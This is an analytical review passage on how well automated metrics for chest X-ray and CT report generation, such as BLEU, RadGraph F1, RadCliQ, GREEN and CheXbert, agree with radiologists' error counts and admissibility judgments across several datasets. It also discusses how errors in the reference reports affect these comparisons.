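Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology-Aware Model-Based Evaluation Metric for Report Generation*, had radiologists count errors in 100 reports generated by M2 Trans (called M2Tr in the paper). The reports were for 80 abnormal and 20 normal studies from IU-Xray, a public collection of chest X-rays, and were chosen from the model's reports on 590 studies to include low, average and high RadCliQ scores. Calamida, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues (2024) later released the reports and error counts in *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)*, as an example of model output that differs a lot from its references.

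Two radiologists listed the abnormal findings in each reference report, compared them with the model's report, and agreed on an error count. They used ReXVal's six error categories plus two more for uncertainty that the model's report adds or omits.

The results are Spearman's ρ, which is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. For weak correlations, ρ is usually about 1.5 times as large as tau, so a ρ of 0.33 corresponds to a tau of about 0.22.

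| Metric | All errors, 100 reports | Significant errors, 100 reports | All errors, 30 worst reports | Significant errors, 30 worst reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| RadCliQ | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

BLEU's direction is slightly uncertain because the 2023 study's note on signs mentions a reversal only for RadGraph F1. The printed direction is probably right, because RadCliQ, which the study describes as a combination of BLEU and RadGraph F1, agrees with the radiologists better than either does.

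With 100 reports, a ρ of 0.33 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.50, so the order of the three metrics is uncertain. The drop from ReXVal is clearer. On two groups of 50 ReXVal reports, Calamida and colleagues found a ρ of 0.68 and 0.73 for RadCliQ. Some drop was to be expected, because Yu and colleagues had fitted RadCliQ to the ReXVal counts. (These two values also make the much lower RadCliQ-v1 results from 2026, on the same two groups, look more like a calculation problem.)

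None of the metrics tracked the number of significant errors in the 30 worst reports, those with more than three errors. With so few reports, the interval around each correlation extends about 0.36 on either side, and leaving out the better reports narrows the range of quality, which lowers correlations. The kind of error may matter too. Of the 154 errors the radiologists found in these reports, 100 were omitted findings and only 17 were false findings. In one case, the reference report described an enlarged heart, congested vessels, two kinds of opacity and edema. The generated report described a single opacity and otherwise normal structures, and the radiologists counted five significant omissions.

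If a model writes a nearly normal report whatever the X-ray shows, its error count depends mainly on how many abnormalities the reference report contains. A metric based on the share of matching content is already close to its minimum after a few omissions, which could explain why the scores hardly distinguish bad reports from very bad ones.

The 2023 study doesn't give the correlations of BERTScore or CheXbert with the radiologists' counts. The released files include both scores for every report, so anyone can calculate the correlations.

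### ReXamine-Global: six hospitals

*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) tested seven metrics on 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 each from hospitals in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The reports vary widely in style. The Taiwanese ones use abbreviations such as "Rt" for right, the German ones are machine translations with odd phrases like "rightly inserted endotracheal tube", and the American ones are long and often have several subsections.

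The candidate reports imitate model output, but no model generated them from X-rays. GPT-4 rewrote each original report in the style of MIMIC-CXR. It then changed a few lines, for example by reversing a finding or altering its size, and kept the others word for word. Each metric scored each candidate twice, once against the original report and once against the rewritten report before the errors were added. An internist and a radiology resident counted the errors. Each read half of the candidates, plus ten more to check how well the two agreed.

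The table gives the average result over the six hospitals, with ranges from the lowest hospital's result to the highest. A positive correlation means the metric agrees with the raters. FineRadScore, an LLM-based scorer, counts the lines that need correcting.

| Metric | Average score: original, rewritten | Spearman's ρ, original | Spearman's ρ, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.20, 0.71 | −0.33 (−0.48 to −0.20) | −0.18 (−0.34 to −0.06) |
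| BERTScore | 0.46, 0.86 | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.17) | −0.09 (−0.33 to 0.07) |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.65, 0.79 | 0.12 (−0.06 to 0.45) | 0.15 (−0.10 to 0.36) |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.42, 0.68 | −0.07 (−0.27 to 0.21) | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.30) |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.52, −0.61 | −0.02 (−0.25 to 0.19) | 0.07 (−0.16 to 0.30) |
| FineRadScore with GPT-4 | 4.29, 4.05 | 0.51 (0.34 to 0.60) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

BLEU-2 rises from 0.20 to 0.71, and the scores from every older metric differ significantly between the two comparisons at all six hospitals. A metric that measured only content would give a candidate the same score both times. But the test exaggerates the effect of style, because most of the candidate's sentences are identical to those in the rewritten report, whereas two radiologists with the same style would still choose different words. GPT-4 may also have changed some content while rewriting, and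 a clinical expert checked only ten of the rewritten reports.

RadCliQ-v1's average score against the rewritten reports is negative, although the raters counted about 3.4 errors per candidate report. Because even averages can be negative, their reciprocals are misleading.

The correlations are close to zero for most of the older metrics and clearly negative for BLEU. Most candidates had only one rater, but noise in the error counts can't be the main reason for these results. FineRadScore correlates fairly well with the same counts, so they must contain information that the older metrics miss. FineRadScore may have some advantage because GPT-4 both inserted the errors and looked for them.

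The differences between hospitals are about what we would expect if each metric worked equally poorly everywhere. With 40 reports per hospital, chance alone gives the correlations with radiologists' judgments a standard deviation of about 0.16. With the original references, the older metrics' correlations have standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.19 across the six hospitals. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that metrics can behave differently from one hospital to another, citing CheXbert similarity, whose correlation ranges from −0.06 in Lebanon to 0.45 in Taiwan.

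BLEU's negative correlation is probably related to report length. When the original report is longer, GPT-4 has more lines to change, so the candidate tends to contain more errors, but it also shares more words with the original. In one example, the original is a single sentence about probable bronchitis. The candidate adds several sentences ruling out other problems, so its BLEU-2 is only 0.09 even though it has just one error. In another, the original describes several tubes and catheters at length, and the candidate has six errors, including wrong sides and a false pneumothorax, but a BLEU-2 of 0.42. The study has only one candidate per original, so it can't show whether BLEU would give a higher score to the better of two candidates for the same patient.

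Another of the study's examples is less convincing evidence that the metric fails. The original report rules out consolidation and pneumonia-like infiltrates, while the candidate reports both as present. The raters counted one error, and Banerjee and colleagues treat the RadGraph F1 of 0.35 as too low for such a good report. The score is low partly because of harmless differences in wording, such as "within the acceptable range" for "normal". But the candidate also gets the main finding wrong, so a low score is reasonable, and counting this as one error understates the problem.

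### The RadEval toolkit's expert data

Xu and colleagues released a set of error counts for reports that three models wrote from actual X-rays. Its 208 references (148 findings sections and 60 impressions) come from MIMIC-CXR and two other archives. Each reference has three candidates, written by CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model trained by the team behind the CheXpert Plus archive. Radiologists counted errors in ReXVal's six categories and a seventh for ungrammatical or unclear writing. The radiologists found an average of 3.94 significant errors per candidate, according to Corbière and colleagues, so these reports are much worse than ReXVal's.

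The table gives taus for significant errors. The first two columns pool all 624 candidates. The last two include only studies whose three candidates get different scores from the metric. Xu and colleagues list only the three best metrics for this analysis. The last column gives the values Corbière and colleagues later calculated.

| Metric | Pooled tau | 95% interval | Selected studies, published | Selected studies, recalculated |
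|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.18 | 0.12 to 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| RadCliQ | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.16 | | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.09 | | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.07 | | 0.12 |
| BLEU | −0.03 | −0.09 to 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| CheXbert | −0.07 | −0.14 to −0.01 | | |

ROUGE-L, RadGraph F1 and BERTScore, the three strongest single metrics on ReXVal, show no clear agreement with radiologists here in the pooled data. BERTScore's tau of 0.03 means that, if there are no ties, it orders 51.5% of pairs correctly, hardly better than guessing. GREEN is the best metric in the table, but its tau is only 0.18, compared with 0.63 on ReXVal.

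The results are slightly better on the selected studies, but the values are hard to compare. Each metric has its own selection, with 188 studies for BERTScore and only 89 for BLEU. Xu and colleagues describe the analysis as a comparison within studies, but Corbière and colleagues, who followed the same scripts, say the scripts pool the reports from the selected studies. The results may therefore still depend partly on which studies are easy. BERTScore's value also fell from 0.16 to 0.06 when Corbière and colleagues recalculated it.

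CheXbert is the only metric whose pooled interval lies entirely below zero, but in studies where its scores vary, they track the number of significant omissions well, with a tau of 0.50. Normal reports might explain this difference. When neither text has a positive label, the CheXbert F1 is undefined, and a program that sets it to 0 gives a correct normal report the worst possible score. If a study had three correct normal candidates, all would score 0, and the study would be excluded from the analysis of studies with varying scores. Xu and colleagues don't say how they handled such reports, so this is only a possibility.

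BERTScore has no clear relation to the number of significant errors in five of the six clinical categories. Xu and colleagues give no BERTScore value for the sixth, omitted findings. BERTScore does correlate with errors of unclear or ungrammatical writing (tau = 0.25), as does RadCliQ (tau = 0.35). Part of both metrics' agreement with the total error count may therefore come from detecting badly written text, which is less useful for finding clinical mistakes.

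### RadPref: ratings as well as errors

RadPref allows metrics to be compared with radiologists' overall ratings. Baharoon and colleagues took 100 reference reports from ReXGradient-160K, an archive of reports from 79 US medical sites, and paired each with two candidate reports. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference) and marked its individual errors.

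A rating lets a radiologist weigh errors by severity, so a report that misses one collapsed lung can get a lower rating (1) than a report with three trivial differences (4). To test a metric, Baharoon and colleagues compare the difference between the two candidate reports' metric scores with the difference between their ratings, so a metric gains no advantage from telling easy studies from hard ones.

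CRIMSON's developers report the older metrics' agreement with the ratings only in a chart, which shows CRIMSON ahead of the rest. Corbière and colleagues give exact values, but for agreement with the error counts. The older metrics' agreement ranges from 0.30 (BLEU) to 0.43 (RadCliQ) for significant errors and from 0.36 to 0.49 for all errors. These values are far below the three radiologists' agreement with one another, 0.77 and 0.89.

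The choice of candidates may have helped the metrics. According to Corbière and colleagues, every pair in the released data has one report from the model MedGemma and one from a GPT model. The published design includes candidates that a language model made by editing reports. If GPT edited the references this way, its candidates would keep much of the original wording and probably contain fewer errors than reports written from the X-ray. Any word-based metric could then score the better candidate higher.

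### CT reports

On MetricEval-BodyCT, where a language model rewrote CT reports in new styles and inserted errors, the older metrics barely agree with radiologists. For significant errors, tau is 0.10 for RadGraph F1 (interval 0.03 to 0.16), 0.06 for ROUGE-L, 0.04 for BERTScore and RadCliQ, and 0.01 for BLEU. The results for all errors are similar, with RadCliQ highest at 0.11.

Metrics developed for chest X-rays do no better on the chest CT reports than on the abdominal ones, so the difference in body part doesn't seem to explain their weak agreement with radiologists. For all errors, RadGraph F1 has a tau of 0.08 on the chest and 0.12 on the abdomen, and ROUGE-L has 0.06 on both.

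The rewriting is a more likely cause. The model used about ten styles, such as terse, itemized or full of measurements, and wrote all three candidates of a study in the same style. A terse candidate with no errors can therefore have a lower word overlap with its reference than a candidate with seven errors whose style is close to the reference. When Corbière and colleagues pool all 300 candidates, these differences in style can easily hide the effect of the inserted errors, which change only a few words.

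### Which metrics keep their place?

Corbière and colleagues compare the same metrics on four datasets. The ReXVal values, most of which come from Ostmeier and colleagues, are for all errors, and the values for the other datasets are for significant errors.

| Metric | ReXVal | RadPref | RadEval toolkit's expert data | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
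| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.03 | 0.01 |

The metrics rank in the same order on RadPref as on ReXVal, although most neighbouring intervals overlap. On the other two datasets, the correlations for RadGraph F1, ROUGE-L and BERTScore are too close to zero for their order to mean much. BLEU is last in all four columns and has the lowest correlations on ReXamine-Global, so its weakness on single reports is the most consistent result. BLEU could still succeed in the random-report check because that check compared averages over many reports.

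RadCliQ, which combines several metrics, agrees with radiologists better than the older single metrics do on RadPref and the toolkit's expert data, and it also leads on RadEvalX. This supports the idea that combining metrics helps a little. But combining them does not prevent poor agreement on the CT reports or ReXamine-Global, where the individual metrics hardly agree with the radiologists.

CheXbert's ranking is the least certain. CheXbert similarity does best of the older metrics on ReXamine-Global, though its correlation is only 0.12 to 0.15. A CheXbert metric comes last on the toolkit's expert data, but Xu and colleagues call it only "chexbert", so it may not be the same measure as CheXbert similarity. Corbière and colleagues don't include CheXbert, but they test SRR-BERT, a newer labeller with 55 labels instead of 14. It reaches 0.52 on RadPref, level with CRIMSON, but only 0.13 on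 both the toolkit's expert data and the CT reports. More detailed labels may help, but they don't prevent the drop on other datasets.

GREEN leads in all four columns but loses most of its agreement with radiologists on the last two datasets, so using a language model doesn't by itself make a scorer reliable on new reports. Corbière and colleagues' own scorer, RadMatch, reaches 0.52 on the toolkit's expert data and 0.45 on the CT reports, so the error counts in both datasets are at least partly predictable from the text.

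### Why does agreement fall?

The preprint's first explanation, low report quality, can't account for all the results. Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to estimate what share of the references' critical and urgent findings the candidate reports convey correctly. The estimate is 42% on ReXVal, 20% on the toolkit's expert data and 90% on the CT reports. The older metrics therefore lose their agreement with radiologists both on reports much worse than ReXVal's and on reports much better.

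Differences in wording could explain more of the evidence. In ReXVal, reports that are worded differently probably often differ in their findings too. In ReXamine-Global and the CT reports, a language model changed the wording whether or not it also inserted an error, and the link between wording and errors mostly disappeared. Models that generate reports from X-rays also have their own styles, which may weaken the link in the toolkit's expert data.

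Giving the reference the same style as the candidate doesn't restore the metrics' agreement with radiologists. On ReXamine-Global, it raised BLEU's correlation only from −0.33 to −0.18, and RadGraph F1's from −0.07 to 0.06. Report length probably explains part of the remaining disagreement, because a long report can contain more errors than a short one and still match a larger share of its reference.

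Length seems to have had the opposite effect on ReXVal. The archive search probably found worse matches for long references, so more errors went with lower scores, which raised the pooled tau. The same metric can therefore look good in one dataset and bad in another because of how researchers made the candidate reports, even if it is equally good in both at comparing two reports on the same patient. RadPref also shows that moderate agreement is possible on full reports.

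Whether the metrics are tested on findings or impressions seems to matter less. ReXVal contains only impressions, but agreement on the 60 impressions in the toolkit's expert data is, as on findings, far lower than on ReXVal. For BERTScore, Xu and colleagues found a tau of 0.23 on these impressions and 0.13 on findings, while Corbière and colleagues calculated 0.05 and 0.09. RadGraph F1 has a tau of 0.08 on impressions and 0.14 on findings.

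The effect of using ratings instead of error counts is still unclear for the older metrics, because their results on RadPref's ratings appear only in the chart. CRIMSON agrees better with the rating differences (0.64) than with the number of significant errors (0.52). But the 0.64 comes from comparing two candidates for the same reference, while the 0.52 comes from pooling all 200 candidates, so the gap may reflect this difference in method rather than the use of ratings. Calculating both within pairs would separate the two effects, and the radiologists have already provided the necessary ratings and error counts.

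## Do the metrics still agree when radiologists judge a report against the image?

The metrics agree with radiologists only partly. In one 2026 study, most metrics scored a model's reports higher on the X-rays where radiologists accepted more of those reports, but CheXbert F1 did not. In another, no older metric agreed with both radiologists better than chance on any one kind of error. Radiologists also found mistakes in the reference reports, so some of the disagreement comes from the reports that the metrics compare against.

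### When the reference misses something

Suppose an X-ray shows a small effusion and a tiny nodule, but the radiologist who wrote the reference missed the nodule. The reference reads "Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." One candidate repeats this and adds "Tiny nodule in the left lung." Another candidate copies the reference exactly.

| | Candidate with the nodule | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
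| BLEU-2 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Errors, judged against the reference | 1 | 0 |
| Errors, judged against the image | 0 | 1 |

Every metric scores the copy higher, and so would a radiologist who compared only the texts, as in ReXVal. A radiologist who looks at the X-ray ranks the copy lower. An LLM-based scorer makes the same mistake as the older metrics if it receives only the two texts, however accurately it interprets them.

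### The CLARITY rubric

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) had radiologists judge reports against the image. Conformal prediction gives the user a set of candidate reports and aims to guarantee that, for example, 70% of such sets contain at least one acceptable report. The guarantee depends on a rule for what is acceptable. Earlier systems based that rule on CheXbert labels, and the researchers wanted to know whether radiologists would accept the same reports.

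The model MedGemma wrote ten findings sections for each of 293 studies, one per patient, from the MIMIC-CXR test set. Two radiologists then reviewed 97 of these studies, with access to the images, the reason for the examination, the original findings and the generated reports.

The rubric, called CLARITY, has 12 categories: diaphragm, pleural effusion, pneumothorax, mediastinum (the central chest), heart, congestion, pneumonia, lung opacity, bones, soft tissue, abdomen and foreign material. For each category, the radiologist marks the report as correct, incorrect or missing something, and separately whether the category is relevant. A report is admissible if every relevant category is correct. Missing a pneumothorax would normally make a report inadmissible, while missing a healed rib fracture might not.

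By this rule, 39.4% of the 970 generated reports were admissible. Admissibility is stricter than an error count in one way, because one relevant error makes a report inadmissible just as five would.

### Errors in the original reports

The radiologists applied the same rubric to the original findings and rated 30 of the 97 as inadmissible. With so few reports, the 95% interval for this share runs from about 23% to 41%.

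An earlier study found far fewer errors in reports from the same archive. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, asked radiologists to correct original and generated reports without telling them which was which. The original reports on abnormal MIMIC-CXR studies averaged 0.13 errors per report, of which 0.10 were clinically significant. Reports by the researchers' own model, Flamingo-CXR, averaged 0.41 errors, of which 0.29 were clinically significant.

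The methods probably explain much of the gap. Tanno's radiologists had to select a passage they disagreed with, which made it hard to record omissions. CLARITY's radiologists checked 12 categories in turn and had a label for missing content. CLARITY may also overstate the problem, because the radiologists rated only the findings section, and some original reports may mention the missing item in the impression. The true share of faulty references is therefore uncertain, but neither study supports treating the original report as free of errors.

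### How 14 metrics compare with CLARITY

For each study, Kontogeorgis and colleagues averaged each metric's scores over the ten generated reports and calculated the share of the ten that were admissible. The table gives Spearman's ρ between these two values across the 97 studies. FORTE, a metric from research on brain CT reports, matches medical terms in four groups. The comparison did not include ROUGE-L.

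| Metric | Spearman's ρ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN (LLM-based) | 0.700 | 0.562 to 0.798 |
| RadCliQ-v1 | 0.479 | 0.295 to 0.630 |
| RadCliQ-v0 | 0.476 | 0.288 to 0.630 |
| BERTScore | 0.467 | 0.282 to 0.624 |
| FORTE, all groups pooled | 0.432 | 0.247 to 0.586 |
| RaTEScore | 0.402 | 0.212 to 0.572 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.386 | 0.181 to 0.565 |
| FORTE, degree | 0.383 | 0.208 to 0.536 |
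| RadGraph F1 | 0.372 | 0.180 to 0.540 |
| BLEU | 0.273 | 0.060 to 0.461 |
| FORTE, impression | 0.235 | 0.016 to 0.445 |
| FORTE, feature | 0.229 | 0.026 to 0.399 |
| FORTE, landmark | 0.135 | −0.068 to 0.310 |
| CheXbert F1 | −0.126 | −0.339 to 0.093 |

Ten of the 14 metrics have a positive correlation that remains statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The paper's abstract describes automated judgments as "largely decoupled from true clinical admissibility", which fits CheXbert F1 but is too strong for the rest. GREEN has a correlation of 0.700, even though it never uses the image and nearly a third of the references it compares candidates with are inadmissible. Faulty references evidently still contain plenty of useful information for a text comparison.

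Both versions of RadCliQ do about as well as BERTScore, the best of their component metrics, and better than the others, as we would expect of a weighted sum. The researchers reversed RadCliQ's sign instead of taking its reciprocal, so the result also makes it seem more likely that the very low RadCliQ values from the 2026 test on ReXVal came from a calculation problem.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues give two reasons for CheXbert F1's failure. The metric penalizes correct findings that the reference omits, and it counts a missed pneumothorax the same as an invented minor bone change. But the first reason also applies to GREEN, so it can't explain the whole difference between the two metrics.

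The number of positive labels may also affect how well CheXbert F1 agrees with radiologists. Suppose a nearly healthy patient's reference mentions only an old fracture, and the candidate leaves it out. CheXbert F1 is 0, but a radiologist may consider the fracture irrelevant and accept the report. For a very sick patient, a candidate might match four of five positive labels and miss only the pneumothorax. Its F1 is 0.89, yet the report is inadmissible. If such cases are common, CheXbert F1 is lowest for nearly healthy patients, whose reports are the easiest to get right.

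### Easy patients and hard patients

Correlating averages over each study's ten reports shows whether a metric's average is higher for patients on whom the model does well, but not whether the metric can identify the best of the ten reports on one patient.

Patients differed greatly in how hard they were to report on. In one of the paper's tests, the conformal method returned all ten reports for every study, yet only 77% of studies had at least one admissible report. If each report had independently had a 39.4% chance of being admissible, the figure would have been 99%. A metric can therefore benefit from distinguishing easy patients from hard ones, as on the pooled ReXVal data.

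Schwartz and colleagues measured how much such differences matter on ReXVal. BLEU-4 ordered 70.7% of pairs correctly when they pooled reports on all studies, but only 45.1% when they compared reports on the same study. Every other reference-based metric they tested also lost at least seven percentage points. Within a study, ROUGE-L ordered 50.2% of pairs correctly, no better than guessing, while RadGraph F1 reached 65.3%. The ReXVal radiologists judged text alone, but the same effect could explain some of the agreement with CLARITY.

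### The RadRef reader study

Schwartz and colleagues also had two radiologists judge 200 reports against the X-ray. The reports came from 100 MIMIC-CXR studies that are not in ReXVal. Each study had its original report and one generated report, written by MAIRA-2 for 50 studies and by LLaVA-Rad for the other 50. The radiologists saw both reports in random order without labels. They marked omissions, which are findings visible on the X-ray but absent from the report, and false findings, which are claims that the X-ray doesn't support. They recorded a wrong side, severity or position as an omission and ignored comparisons with earlier images.

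The researchers wanted to test RadRef, their proposed metric, which needs no reference report. An image model estimates how likely each of 69 findings is, and a language model lists which findings the report describes as present or absent. The score rises when the two match. A variant, RadRef-FF, counts only findings that the report describes as present but the image model rates as unlikely.

The two radiologists often disagreed. When they ranked each study's original and generated reports by number of omissions, the tau-b between their rankings was only 0.386 (interval 0.20 to 0.55). The tau-b between RadRef and their average was 0.295 (0.10 to 0.47). The conventional metrics can't be compared this way because they use the original report as their reference, so it would always get a perfect score.

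The metrics can still rank the 100 generated reports. The table shows how often each scorer put two reports on different patients in the same order as one of the radiologists did. An asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The comparison omits pairs in which the radiologist counted the same number of errors in both reports, and it counts tied scores as half right.

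| Scorer | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 63.4* | 53.5 | 47.4 | 62.7* |
| ROUGE-L | 58.2 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 65.7* |
| BERTScore | 56.5 | 50.2 | 59.0 | 67.7* |
| CheXbert F1 | 64.2* | 51.6 | 48.5 | 60.8 |
| CheXbert similarity | 62.9* | 48.0 | 55.3 | 63.2 |
| RadGraph F1 | 60.3* | 50.4 | 42.9 | 57.7 |
| GREEN (LLM-based) | 61.0* | 53.4 | 51.6 | 58.7 |
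| CRIMSON (LLM-based) | 63.1* | 49.2 | 75.8* | 76.0* |
| RadRef | 64.1* | 53.0 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| RadRef-FF | | | 53.4 | 61.7* |
| The other radiologist | 65.6* | 62.7* | 71.0* | 57.5* |

Four of the six older metrics beat chance on omissions with reader 1, but none did with reader 2. On false findings, three beat chance with reader 2 and none did with reader 1. A study with only one of these radiologists could have reached a different conclusion about the same metric depending on which radiologist it used.

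On omissions, the best metrics agree with the radiologists almost as well as the radiologists agree with each other, but a metric could do better than that. If the counts were normally distributed, 64% agreement between two readers would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.43. By the earlier reasoning, a perfect metric could then reach a correlation of √0.43, or about 0.65, with either reader, which means ordering about 73% of pairs the same way as that reader.

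The clearest result in the table is CRIMSON's on false findings. CRIMSON compares only texts, yet it predicts the false findings each radiologist marked better than the other radiologist does, and much better than RadRef-FF, which uses the image. A radiologist's report, even with its omissions, can be a better guide to what is on the X-ray than an image model's estimates.

Schwartz and colleagues emphasize that no metric significantly outperforms RadRef on omissions, but this doesn't show that RadRef is as good as the others. For instance, CheXbert F1's tau-b is 0.056 higher than RadRef's, with an interval for the difference from −0.11 to 0.22, so CheXbert F1 could be clearly better or somewhat worse. RadRef's practical advantage is that it can score a report before a radiologist has written one.

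In a smaller test, two radiologists saw both the image and the reference report and counted errors in 47 generated reports. *Automatic Radiology Report Generation* (Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues, 2025) describes the agreement between their counts and BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and BERTScore as "not very high". Each radiologist found no errors in 29 of the reports, and the metrics' scores varied widely among reports with few errors. Because so many reports tied, even a metric that ranked them perfectly, with no ties of its own, could reach a tau-b of only 0.75 against the first radiologist's counts.

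### The reference report as a standard

Errors in the reference reports matter more as models improve. On abnormal MIMIC-CXR studies, Tanno and colleagues found 0.29 clinically significant errors per generated report and 0.10 per reference report. If each error appears as one difference between the two reports, the reference is wrong in about 26% of the differences. On abnormal studies from hospitals in India, they found 0.09 significant errors per generated report and 0.11 per reference report. On the same assumption, the reference would be wrong in 55% of those differences, so most of the penalties from a metric that penalized every difference would fall where the model was right.

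Even a correct reference is only one of many possible correct reports. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used a language model to rewrite references in 12 ways, for example with more anatomical detail or fewer normal findings. Radiologists checked 480 rewritten reports and judged that 98.8% would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals. When the researchers shortened the normal findings in the MIMIC-CXR references but left the reports being scored unchanged, the model CheXOne rose from third to first place on RadCliQ-v1, and Libra fell from first to second.

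The choice of standard also affects evaluations of programs that only label X-rays. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels that experts assigned from the images of 650 studies with labels they assigned from the reports, and finds that the highest-ranked classifier changes with which set is used as the standard.

The two RadRef readers agreed only weakly, which shows that a radiologist's error count based on the image may be wrong, just as a reference may be. Several radiologists could instead check the references against the images and correct them before anyone calculates a metric. This would remove some errors, but not the effects of style.

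### What about a hundred studies can show

With 97 studies, Kontogeorgis and colleagues can rule out a strong positive correlation between CheXbert F1 and CLARITY, since the interval has an upper end of 0.093. They can also show that GREEN does better than BLEU. But they can't rank RadCliQ, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, whose intervals extend nearly 0.2 on either side of the estimate. Narrowing the interval for RadCliQ-v1 to 0.05 on either side would take about 1,100 studies.

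Neither sample is random. The CLARITY radiologists labelled as many studies as they could in the time available, and Schwartz and colleagues drew theirs from a collection in which they had deliberately included more abnormal cases. Both used MIMIC-CXR, so the results may differ at other hospitals. The CLARITY paper gives no figure for agreement between its two radiologists, which makes it hard to judge how far GREEN's 0.700 is from the best possible result.

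The samples also can't show whether the metrics rank models correctly. CLARITY covers only one model, and in the RadRef study MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad wrote reports on different patients. But the CLARITY data include ten reports on each patient, all judged against the same image. Comparing each patient's admissible and inadmissible reports would show whether a metric can identify the better report when the case is equally difficult.
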